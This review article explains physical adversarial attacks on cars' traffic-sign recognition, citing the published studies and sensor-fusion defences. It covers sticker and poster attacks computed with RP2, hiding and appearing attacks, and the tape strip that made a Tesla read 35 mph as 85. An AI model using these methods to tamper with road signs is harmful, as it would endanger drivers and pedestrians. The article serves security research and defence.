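# Adversarial attacks on traffic-sign recognition: stickers, projected images, printed photographs and the response of sensor fusion

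## How a car reads a sign, and what an attacker can change

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) finds road signs in a car's camera images and identifies each one. It first reached the market in 2008, for speed limits, and is now common. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found TSR in at least thirteen. In these cars it is part of a driver-assistance system (ADAS), which warns the driver, brakes or steers while a human stays responsible. Driverless cars also have to obey signs, but they have no driver to notice a mistake.

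An adversarial attack on traffic-sign recognition deliberately changes what the camera records so that the software gets a sign wrong. Researchers have done this with stickers, projected light and printed pictures. The effect on the road depends on which part of the system makes the error and how the other parts respond.

### One stop sign, from camera to brake

As a car approaches a stop sign, a camera behind the windshield records a frame, which is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. A neural network called a detector processes the frame and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label ("stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. An attacker therefore only needs to lower the stop sign's score below that threshold to remove the sign from all later processing.

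A detector finds objects in an image and names them. A classifier is a network that does only the naming, taking an image filled by one object and outputting a label. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions of the frame, then classify each region. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and labels together in a single pass. Wang and colleagues describe one-stage designs as valued for speed and two-stage designs for accuracy. Much of the early research attacked classifiers alone, which turned out to be easier to attack than detectors.

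A car receives many frames of the same sign as it approaches, and a tracker links the detections from one frame to the next so that the car does not lose the sign if detection fails in a single frame. Ordinary tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but several production cars keep it until they have passed the sign's position. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization.

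Cars respond to a recognized sign in different ways. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, divides the software of a self-driving vehicle into perception, planning and control. Each module relies on the output of the one before it, so a wrong label in perception can lead to a braking error. Many cars on sale only show the sign as an icon on the dashboard. Others sound a warning or change speed, and Tesla's driver assistance can stop the car at a stop sign. In the cars that Wang and colleagues drove, the icon for a new speed limit appeared only once the car was about halfway past the sign, because the limit applies from there, while the icon for a stop sign had to appear before the car reached it.

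### How slight changes add up

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest account of why such inputs exist, and following it takes only a little arithmetic.

A very simple model could multiply each number in an image by a weight and add up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit". An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours holds 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. In this example, a clean picture of a stop sign gives a total of +2.

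An attacker who knows the weights can change every number by 0.02, in whichever direction lowers the total. That is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and hardly anyone would notice it. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, each change lowers the total by 0.001 on average, and all 3,072 changes together lower it by 3.07. The total then falls from +2 to −1.07, and the label changes to "speed limit".

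In general, for a step of size ε, weights of average size m and n input numbers, the total shifts by ε × m × n. More pixels mean a larger shift, even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. The shifts add up because every change pushes the total in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total in this example by less than 0.1.

How far this arithmetic applies to deep networks, which compute more than a single sum, is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for it to hold. Their attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by one step in that direction. With a step of a quarter of the brightness range, far larger than in the example above, one network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered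 images. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that it fails. The original image and its altered version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network's response was more non-linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. The attack works on both linear and deep models, but the sum is exact only for a linear model and is best taken as a rough intuition for a deep one.

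### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

Attacks on sign recognition differ in the error they are meant to cause. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign or object. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes posters and stickers that cause a detector to miss a real stop sign when placed over it. A car that relied on that detector alone would drive into the junction. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign or object that is not there. For example, a car could brake in moving traffic because its system detects a printed poster beside a fast road as a stop sign.

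In an altering attack, the system reads a real sign as a different sign. In the best-known case, a classifier labelled a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" after Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on it (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). For the driver, this has the same effect as a hiding attack, because the car doesn't recognise the stop sign, but it also adds a false instruction.

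Attackers also differ in what they know. The arithmetic above is for a white-box attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the target model. Eykholt and colleagues used this kind of attack. They argued that an attacker could closely approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, and that anyone building defences needs to know what the most powerful attacker can do. The second reason is sound even if the first is not. Wang and colleagues disagree with the first, arguing that the software in production cars is closed and that no general method exists for recovering it.

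Attackers who can't see inside a system usually use a transfer attack. They design the pattern on a model they have, called the surrogate, and use it on the target. This can work because different networks often make the same mistakes, but the pattern tends to be less effective on the target. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit-recognition network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images computed on itself and 40.9% of those computed on a second, more robust network.

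Percentages like these are attack success rates, meaning the share of frames or trials in which the attack works as intended. Frames and trials are easy to confuse. If a sticker hides a stop sign in 80 of the 100 frames a car records on its approach, the success rate per frame is 80%. But the detector still found the sign in the other 20 frames, which may be enough for the tracker, in which case the success rate per approach is zero.

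### Why a printed pattern is harder than an altered file

In a digital attack, the attacker edits the image file, so every pixel reaches the network exactly as intended. A physical attack changes an object on the street, and that change must pass through air, lens and sensor before reaching the network. Eykholt and colleagues list several obstacles. Distance and angle change continuously as the car moves. Light and weather vary, and the lens or sign may be dirty. The attacker controls the face of the sign but not the background. A camera may not register very faint changes, and printers do not reproduce every colour accurately. Motion also blurs the image.

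Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much an adversarial patch's effect weakens when it is printed. They computed patches for five objects, including a car and a stop sign, and tested them on two detectors. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence was 0.97. It fell to 0.66 with the patch pasted into the image file, but only to 0.90 with the same patch printed on an industrial printer and stuck to the object. Between the digital patches and the camera's images of the prints, 99.34% of pixels differed. Even photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart in a laboratory, differed in 78% of their pixels on average. Both percentages count any difference, even a single brightness step, so the confidence figures are a better measure of what printing changes. The patches were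 made with a software library's default settings, and a more careful attacker might lose less of the effect in printing.

Distance was the first obstacle researchers examined closely. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered pictures of stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to imitate a full-size sign seen from several metres away. The fine patterns blurred with distance, and for one of the three attack methods, 32% of the altered signs no longer worked as attacks at 0.5 metres and 86% no longer did at 1.5 metres.

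The experiment could not fully support the paper's title. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered prints, so it was performing poorly even without an attack. One pattern, which the team had computed against a classifier, worked better, not worse, from further away, probably because it was coarser. Fine detail is harder to see from a distance, but an attacker can respond by using coarser shapes.

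Later that year the same team tested detectors on the stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues had used to fool classifiers. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published photographs and videos. Both found the doctored signs in all the photographs, and in the videos they detected them about as well as real ones. The team attributed this to a difference between classifiers and detectors. The classifier had received images cropped closely around the sign and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to place its own box, which is always a little off, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled by the time the detector identifies the sign.

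Lu and colleagues said that they had found no evidence of a physical attack on a detector but had not shown that one was impossible, and they included the word "currently" in their title. Within a year, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* reported stop signs that a detector missed.

Attackers now search for a pattern that works on average across many pictures of the sign, instead of computing one for a single picture. The pictures include simulated images and real photographs taken from different distances and angles. They confine the pattern to the sign's surface and favour colours that a printer can reproduce. As a result, the pattern has to be large and bold, so passers-by see the stickers but take them for graffiti. In the physical world, "adversarial" means that people still read the sign correctly, even if they notice the stickers.

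Yuan and Zhang (2026) found in *AdvScene* that even when a patch designed this way succeeded from the view for which it was computed, it often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. They reconstructed real places in three dimensions from photographs, attached a fixed patch to an object in each, and calculated what a camera would record from many positions. The tests covered 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes from data published by the robotaxi company Waymo.

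Their method also exposed a weakness in the common shortcut of warping a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into test images. For close, slanted views, the shortcut could predict a high success rate when the real patch almost never worked. The reconstructions matched physical photographs much better, so success rates based only on the shortcut are somewhat suspect.

Studies differ on what weakens an attack. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches along the edges of traffic signs and found that they stayed effective across viewing angles but became less effective with distance. The test signs were printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, so the distances do not translate directly to a road.

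### Other sensors, and ways to combine them

All of these attacks target the camera, which measures the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction but does not measure distance directly. LiDAR measures distance by timing laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, each with a brightness value. Radar uses radio waves to measure how far away objects are and how fast they are approaching or receding, but it gives only a coarse idea of their shape. An ultrasonic sensor times the echo of a sound pulse over a few metres, which helps with parking but is of little use here.

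*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of how vehicles combine sensor data, rates radar highest in rain and fog, and rates LiDAR well at night but poorly in fog. Only the camera records colour, and it is also the sensor that picks out lettering, so the car gets a sign's content mainly from the one sensor that stickers and projectors can deceive.

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one description of the scene. Wei and colleagues describe it as three operations: merging, extracting features (turning raw data into the intermediate numbers inside a network), and producing an output such as a list of detected objects. The types of fusion differ in when the merging happens.

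- **Early fusion** merges the raw data, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image, and then extracts features and produces an output from the combination.
- **Feature-level fusion** extracts features from each sensor's data separately, merges the features, and produces one output from them. It is the most widely used type.
- **Late fusion** lets each sensor's own software produce finished detections and merges those.

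The timing of fusion matters to an attacker. In early and feature-level fusion, the network processes altered pixels together with the LiDAR points, and the pixels' influence on the result depends on what the network learned in training. In late fusion, the camera's detections are already complete, so the system can compare a false sign with the other sensors' lists of detections. Khan and colleagues describe a typical comparison, in which the system projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the camera image and divides the area it shares with the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two detections as one object.

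The remaining boxes have no match from another sensor. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian and the LiDAR does not. Under an agreement rule, the system acts only if two or more sensors detect the object, so the car drives on. Under an any-sensor rule, one detection is enough, so the car brakes. An agreement rule makes appearing attacks harder and hiding attacks easier, while an any-sensor rule does the reverse.

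### Research models, products and driverless cars

The same sticker can be used against a research model, a driver-assistance product or a driverless car, which are very different targets. A research model is a network that scientists train themselves or download, then run on photographs or video. It usually has no tracker, dashboard or brakes, and the researchers can inspect every weight. A driver-assistance product is closed software in a car that people can buy. Outsiders have to work out its tracking and display rules from its behaviour, and a human driver may notice a stop sign that the car missed. A driverless car has no driver to notice a missed sign, but it typically carries several kinds of sensor and a detailed map.

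Engineers grade automation from level 0, where the system at most warns or briefly intervenes, to level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. Driver assistance covers the lower levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver constantly supervises. Robotaxis operate at level 4, without a driver but only within a set area.

A result on one of these targets is weak evidence about the others, and most results come from research models. Wang and colleagues counted six earlier studies that had fooled sign recognition in the physical world with stickers or posters. Two of them tested cars on sale, and each tested only one car model. Fusion has received even less attention. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, and only a few examined systems that combine sensors.

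## Stickers on a stop sign: the 2018 experiments and what followed

The standard reference for sticker attacks is a set of experiments that Eykholt and colleagues posted in July 2017 and presented at a computer vision conference in 2018. Later attacks still build on their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). Its reported success rates are now mainly of historical interest because they were measured on two small networks that the team trained itself, but the debate over what the experiments proved is still relevant.

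### How RP2 computes a sticker

A digital attack on a single picture x looks for the smallest change δ that makes a classifier label x + δ as some other sign, the target y*. RP2 looks for a single δ that works across many pictures, by making this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) ), y* )

Minimizing the long term on the right pushes the classifier toward the target. Each xᵢ is a picture of the stop sign, f is the classifier, and J is the loss, a number that shrinks as the classifier's output approaches the target. Usually, J is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the target. The loss is 0.01 if the classifier gives "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

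Averaging favors patterns that work fairly well across conditions over those that work very well in only some. Suppose one pattern reaches a probability of 0.99 from nearby but only 0.01 from far away, while another reaches 0.6 at both distances. Their average losses are 2.3 and 0.5, so the search selects the second. Eykholt and colleagues averaged over real photographs as well as copies that software had cropped, brightened or distorted, because simulated changes alone can miss physical effects. The function Tᵢ fits the pattern to each picture, so if the sign leans in a photograph, the pattern leans with it.

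M is the mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 wherever a sticker may go and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the stickers, including those to the background. The team shaped the mask to look like graffiti. They found that the stickers' position affected the success rate, and concluded that a sign has stronger and weaker areas for classification.

For each colour in the pattern, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. The product is zero if the colour matches one of them exactly, while a colour far from anything printable adds a penalty. The remaining term, ‖M·δ‖, measures the overall size of the change, and the weight λ sets how heavily that size is penalised. With a high λ the search produces a fainter pattern, which is usually somewhat less reliable.

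### Fifteen photographs and a short drive

The team tested RP2 on two classifiers. LISA-CNN was trained on the 17 most common signs in an American collection and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and scored 95.7%. Both took images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

For the laboratory test, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The best-known version carried black and white stickers in an abstract design. LISA-CNN labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs, which is the source of the "100%" in the paper's abstract. The margin was sometimes small. From 5 feet and 45 degrees, the network gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. Stickers that spelled out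 graffiti words produced the target label in 10 of the 15 photographs.

For the road test, the team drove towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a smartphone, and classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN gave the target label in 84.8% of the frames with the abstract stickers and in every frame with a full-size poster that covered the sign with a fainter pattern. It labelled an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame. A separate set of stickers made GTSRB-CNN output "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15 photographs and in 87.5% of the frames from the moving car.

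In all these tests, a person cropped each image to the sign before the classifier received it. When the team used a partly random crop instead, the abstract stickers produced the target label in about 70% of images on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Overall, the networks misclassified 90% and 100% of the images, respectively. These overall error rates matter more for a driver approaching a junction, because any wrong label means the system misses the stop sign. But even the random crops contained most of the sign and little else, unlike the images a car receives.

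### The objection from distance, and how it fell

Lu and colleagues based their objection on the cropping. They had found that two standard detectors recognised the stickered signs in the published footage about as well as real ones. They attributed this partly to the imprecise boxes that detectors draw, but also to the number of pixels involved. In a tight crop of 32 by 32 pixels, nearly every pixel belongs to the sign, so changing a few of them has a large effect. Each prediction in the YOLO detector, by contrast, drew on at least 64 by 64 pixels, including background.

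The experiments also left unclear why a pattern would keep its effect across a range of distances and viewing angles. That would require the network's mistakes to be related across viewpoints in some orderly way, and nobody had shown why they should be. Close cropping of the images seemed a simpler explanation.

In their own road test, Lu and colleagues had fixed altered prints to a real stop sign and driven towards it with YOLO running in the car at two frames a second. YOLO rarely missed the sign. In one run it labelled a print as a sports ball for two frames and got the rest right. They argued that a pattern fools a detector only within a narrow band of distances, so a car that takes a majority vote over recent frames will still stop. But the prints came from methods that predate RP2 and compute a change for one picture at a time, and the team admitted that its attack on the detector directed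 much of its effort at irrelevant outputs. The test was a fair trial of the attacks available at the time, but it could not rule out that better ones would succeed.

Better attacks appeared by December 2017, some of them from the sceptics. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including as physical objects, though the changes had to be large. In the same month, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) described a stickered stop sign that the two detectors found only when the camera was 3 or 4 feet away, too close for a moving car to stop in time.

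*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, by largely the same team that developed RP2, followed with the full account in 2018. The team attacked YOLO v2, which divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. A hiding attack fails if the detector finds a stop sign with enough confidence in even one box, so the team changed the loss to the highest stop-sign probability in any box and searched for patterns that lowered it. They moved and rotated the sign at random during the search, because their early patterns had stopped working as soon as the sign shifted within the image. They also replaced the penalty on size with one on differences between neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that remained effective from further away.

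The team computed the patterns on YOLO v2 and then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, as a transfer attack. These are the shares of frames in which each detector missed the sign:

| Attack and setting | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

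Under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed, YOLO v2 would have missed the sign in all of these tests. Faster R-CNN would have detected it outdoors, where it found the sign in most frames. The objection therefore failed against an attacker who knows the detector but remained partly valid against one who doesn't.

The paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed on the same approach, so the stickers may not have caused all of the misses. The videos also began only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road, so it would have to detect the sign well before that point.

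In the same paper, the team also tested an appearing attack. YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames when several copies of a printed sticker were placed on a cupboard and an office wall, at distances of no more than 10 feet. The team called this result preliminary.

### Longer distances and a moving car

In *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), presented at a security conference in 2019, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues tried to widen the range of distances at which attacks worked. They wanted patterns that would work from 1 to 25 metres away and from up to 60 degrees to the side. By their comparison, the attack in *ShapeShifter* (2018), which altered the whole face of a stop sign except the word "STOP", worked up to 12 metres and 15 degrees.

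For hiding attacks, Zhao and colleagues added two techniques to the averaging in RP2. They disturbed the network's intermediate features as well as its final output, so that less of the sign's appearance would reach the later layers. They also placed the simulated sign in realistic street scenes, at a plausible size and position, instead of on random backgrounds. The street scenes helped more, raising the share of frames in which YOLO v3 missed the sign from 31% to 53% over head-on views from 5 to 25 metres. Disturbing the features raised it further to 60%.

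Realistic scenes matter because detectors use context. Outdoors, Zhao and colleagues' stickers hid a stop sign without its pole in 76.6% of frames, but hid one mounted on a pole in only 53%. In an indoor corridor, they hid the sign with its pole in 92.4% of frames. The abstract's "up to 92.4%" comes from this indoor test, so it is weak evidence of a threat to traffic.

For appearing attacks, Zhao and colleagues used a poster with one pattern nested inside another. The whole poster can fool the detector from far away, and the centre alone can do so from nearby, where it takes up about as many pixels. These attacks worked best from close up and head-on, where the camera records the pattern clearly. Hiding attacks worked best from far away and from the side. Across all angles, they made the sign disappear in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because the detector recognises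 a sign more easily as it gets closer. YOLO v3 found an unaltered sign about as well from the side as from the front, so Zhao and colleagues credit their method for most of the success from the side.

The team also filmed the signs from a moving car, at about 6 and 30 km/h, on a straight road and while turning at a crossroads. The attacks worked in 60% to 81% of frames, and the higher speed made little difference. The team ran these phone recordings through a detector, so no car reacted to the signs.

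Whether fooling the detector in 60% or 70% of frames is enough depends on how those frames are distributed. If the detector finds the sign in every third frame, a tracker will bridge the gaps. Zhao and colleagues therefore also reported results for the 100 consecutive frames, a little over three seconds of video, in which the attack succeeded most often at distances beyond 10 metres. Outdoors, all but one of their sticker styles hid the sign from YOLO v3 in at least 93% of those frames. Such a run could outlast ordinary tracking, but a car with spatial memorization would need to detect the sign only once before or after it.

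The attacks transferred unevenly to other detectors. Outdoors, stickers computed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames, while stickers computed on YOLO v3 mostly hid it in less than 20%. The YOLO v3 posters transferred better, causing three other detectors to falsely report a stop sign in roughly half of the outdoor frames. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a detector trained to be very sensitive to stop signs is hard to hide one from and, for the same reason, easy to trick into a false alarm. An attacker who can't inspect the target detector has little way of knowing beforehand which case applies.

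### Why not just knock the sign over?

All of these patterns are easy to see. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes adversarial changes as imperceptible to human eyes, which is true of many digital attacks but not of these. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes changes to traffic signs as especially hard to conceal because the signs are so plain and uniform that any addition stands out.

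*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the mathematics behind the RP2 stop sign may be wasted effort if the attack is visible anyway. Putting a bag over a sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it down takes less skill and works on every car. Signs also blow over in storms, and some junctions lack signs they should have. A self-driving car must cope with all of this, so its designers already have to make it safe when its sign detector fails.

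This is a good argument about hiding attacks, because a car that can safely cross a junction whose stop sign has fallen down can also safely cross one whose stop sign it has failed to detect. Unlike a bag, though, stickers leave the sign readable to human drivers, who still stop, so nobody has much reason to report it and cars can go on missing it for months. The argument is weaker for altering and appearing attacks, because a car that reads "Speed Limit 80" at a junction gets a wrong instruction rather than none.

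In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz examine how hard the attacks are to carry out from a security analyst's perspective. They ask whether someone else can reproduce a published attack and whether it can work under real conditions. They warn against assuming either, since research code is often incomplete and may differ from the version that produced the published results.

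### Signs that were never signs

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) extended attacks beyond existing traffic signs. A sign classifier labels any image it receives, even a shop logo, but its label for an ordinary logo usually has low confidence and changes from frame to frame, so a well-designed system ignores it. The team altered logos and blank round signs until the classifier labelled them as a chosen traffic sign with high confidence and from many views.

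They mounted two printed examples of each kind by a road and drove past at about 16 km/h. The altered blank signs received the target label in 96.5% of frames and the logos in 52.5%. Real traffic signs altered to read as a different sign received theirs in 92.8%, although in that test the attack only had to turn one speed limit into another. All three percentages exclude any frames in which the system did not detect a sign.

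*DARTS* also describes an attack that uses a lenticular print, the ridged kind found on postcards that change as you tilt them, to show one sign to a driver and another to a camera mounted at a different height. Indoors, from 1.9 metres, the classifier correctly read whichever sign faced it. The attack involves no adversarial example, and a more accurate classifier would not help because the camera would still capture a different sign from the one the driver sees.

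### Edge patches and a small test car

Recent work has tried to make the patches less conspicuous. *The Outline of Deception* notes that most sticker attacks cover the digits or arrows that drivers look at first, so its patch is a thin ring that follows the sign's outline and leaves the middle clear. The attack keeps RP2's mask and its averaging over simulated views. It mainly adds penalties for looking out of place. One measures the colour difference between the ring and its surroundings on a scale that matches human perception, and others compare texture. The texture penalties take full effect only once the colours are close, since people don't notice a mismatch in texture while the colours clash.

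The edge patches had a best success rate of 90%. The attack is designed only to lower the score of the correct label, so any wrong label counts as a success. This is an easier goal than making the classifier output "Speed Limit 45", as in 2018. The attack also targets classifiers that receive an image of the sign alone. Lu and colleagues objected to RP2 in 2017 that fooling such a classifier does not show that a detector would miss the sign in a full street scene, and the same objection applies to the edge patches.

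In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested patches against a detector running on a QCar, a small research vehicle. They trained the detector on sign images pasted into scenes from the car's own camera, so that poor training could not explain a failure. The patches came from an image generator and began as pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. The team computed them on a larger version of the detector and tested them on the compact version in the car, with the car and sign stationary.

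At 0.3 metres, the largest animal patches lowered the detector's average confidence in the stop sign from 0.78 to between 0.42 and 0.46. At 0.9 metres, they lowered it by less than 0.02. Confidence in the clean sign ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 depending on distance, so at 0.9 metres the patches had less effect than changing the distance did. The study measured only confidence, and whether a car would miss a sign at 0.42 depends on the confidence threshold it uses.

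The most useful part of D’Urso and colleagues' study is a control that the RP2 experiments lacked, in which they stuck plain white and plain black squares on the sign. At 0.3 metres, the large squares lowered confidence by 0.27 and 0.23, which is most of what the computed patches achieved. At 0.6 metres, the large black square did more than any of the animals. Much of the effect therefore came from covering part of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues compared their stickered signs with clean ones, so their experiments don't show how much a blank sticker of the same shape would have done, and neither do the later experiments on detectors. A blank sticker could hardly have produced "Speed Limit 45" so consistently, but it might explain part of the effect of hiding attacks.

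### Defences, and what each one promises

Adversarial training includes altered images, with their correct labels, in a network's training. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a version that minimises the average of the loss on an ordinary image and the loss on an altered copy, made with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. In digital tests, the defence reduced the share of altered traffic signs that received the attacker's chosen label from 54.3% to 2.5%. For altered logos, the share fell from 85.7% to 11.4%. The network was trained on traffic signs, so the defence was weaker on objects unlike those in the training data. The defence has no effect against lenticular prints.

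Adversarial training does not guarantee protection. It makes a network resistant to changes like those in its training, but *ShapeShifter* leaves open whether that resistance extends to large, obvious changes such as a repainted stop sign. It may also reduce accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues report 96.4% on ordinary signs for the adversarially trained network and 98.5% for the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* questions whether the added resistance is worth the lost accuracy, since cars encounter far more ordinary signs than altered ones. Evtimov and colleagues still judged adversarial training the most effective defence available in 2017, because the alternatives had failed once attackers designed their patterns with the defence in mind.

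Cleaning up the image before recognition, for instance by compressing or blurring it, takes fewer resources, but Zhao and colleagues argued that it was unlikely to stop their stickers, because the search had already selected patterns that survive resizing, distortion and noise. Any pattern that still works after being printed and filmed from a moving car has already withstood much more distortion than a blur filter adds.

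Certified patch defences prove mathematically that a sticker up to a certain size cannot change the classifier's label for a given image. In a simplified example, a classifier divides an image of a stop sign into 100 regions, and each region votes on the label using only what lies inside it. Seventy vote "Stop" and 30 vote "Speed Limit". A sticker that touches 15 regions can change at most 15 votes, so "Stop" still wins by at least 55 to 45. This holds whatever is printed on the sticker and wherever it is placed, so the defence doesn't depend on predicting the attack. PatchGuard, a defence for classifiers, applies the same principle by limiting each part of the network to a small area of the image and masking areas with suspicious influence.

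*DetectorGuard* (2021) extends the idea to attacks that hide objects from detectors. It runs a patch-resistant classifier alongside an ordinary detector and raises an alarm if the classifier finds an object for which the detector has drawn no box. For objects the proof covers, the system either detects the object or raises the alarm, but after an alarm the car must still identify the object.

The proof holds only if the stickers are no larger than it assumes. In the example, a sticker that touches 20 regions can force a tie, and so can several smaller ones that touch 20 between them. A poster over the whole sign leaves no uncovered regions to outvote the covered ones. A faraway sign is also a problem because it fills few regions to begin with. The guarantee applies to each image separately. If the vote on a clean sign is 52 to 48, the system may well be right, but the proof rules out almost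 no attacks.

Comparing successive video frames uses information that a single image lacks. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes a measure of how well a detector's results agree from one frame to the next, and treats a sudden disagreement as a sign of a possible attack. The same work found that tracking makes attacks harder but that carefully designed patterns still get through. This check suits patterns that work in some frames and not others, like the prints Lu and colleagues drove towards in 2017. It is less suited to a sticker that hides the sign in nearly every frame, because the detector's results then stay very consistent.

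**Checks on shape and colour** rely on the rules for how signs must look. An American stop sign is a red octagon and an American speed limit sign is a white rectangle, so a system that measures the outline separately could reject "Speed Limit 45" on an octagon, which would have caught the most famous result of 2018. It could also reject a stop sign reported on an office cupboard. The check offers no proof of security, but an attacker must deceive two quite different methods at once.

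Checking a sign's shape and colour has had little testing as a defence. The system in *DARTS* began with a shape test, but used it to find signs, searching each frame for circles and passing them to the classifier. The altered logos and blank signs were round, so they passed. Shape can't separate one speed limit from another, or one warning sign from another, and many attacks that alter a sign change its reading only to another sign of the same type. Colour shifts with fading paint and evening light, so the tolerances have to be wide. The edge patches of 2025 are designed to match the sign's colours and sit on the outline that a shape check would measure. A full-size print of a genuine sign passes every such check, because its shape and colours are correct.

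## Tests on production cars: tape on a speed limit sign, and printed attacks on four models

Researchers who test a production car see only the sign shown on the dashboard, without the detector's boxes or confidence scores. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) worked under that restriction at Harman, a maker of car electronics, in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They trained their own classifiers on German speed limit signs, used them to compute altered signs with an extended version of the method in *DARTS*, and drove a production car past the printed signs. They altered only speed limit signs because most systems on the market read only those, and they kept the changes to shades of grey so that the pattern could pass for wear or sun damage. They initially guessed that fewer than 5% of the signs would also fool the car's unknown network, but enough did for them to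 report consistent misreadings on the road. They called this the first physical attack on a commercial classifier.

The next well-known test, seven months later, went a step further, because the car also changed its speed.

### Tape on a 35 mph sign

In February 2020, after 18 months of work on sign recognition, the security company McAfee published *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles*. The team first designed stickers that made its own webcam-fed classifier label a stop sign as "Added Lane". Cars did not yet brake for stop signs, so the team moved on to speed limits and got the classifier to read a 35 mph sign as 45. It then showed a stickered sign to two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X. Both used a camera system with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier that Intel owned. The Model X read 35 mph (56 km/h) as 85 mph (137 km/h).

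The team then removed stickers one at a time to find out when the error would stop. The car still displayed 85 when only one strip of black tape remained, about 5 centimetres long, which extended the middle bar of the 3. This famous version of the attack relies little on the mathematics of adversarial examples. Nobody computed the tape's position using a surrogate model, and a 3 with a longer middle bar looks a little like an 8.

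It also didn't work every time. According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), the team tested the Model X 125 times over four days with various sticker arrangements. The team put the strip on the 3 in 43 of those tests, and the camera read 85 in 25 of them, a rate of 58% per trial (not per frame).

A misread sign alone changed only the display. For the misreading to affect the car's speed, the car also needed Speed Assist, a feature Tesla introduced in 2014, and adaptive cruise control that could take its set speed from Speed Assist. The driver then had to double-tap the cruise control lever. When the driver did this, the car adopted the wrong limit every time and began to accelerate. McAfee found this behaviour only in the first version of the feature.

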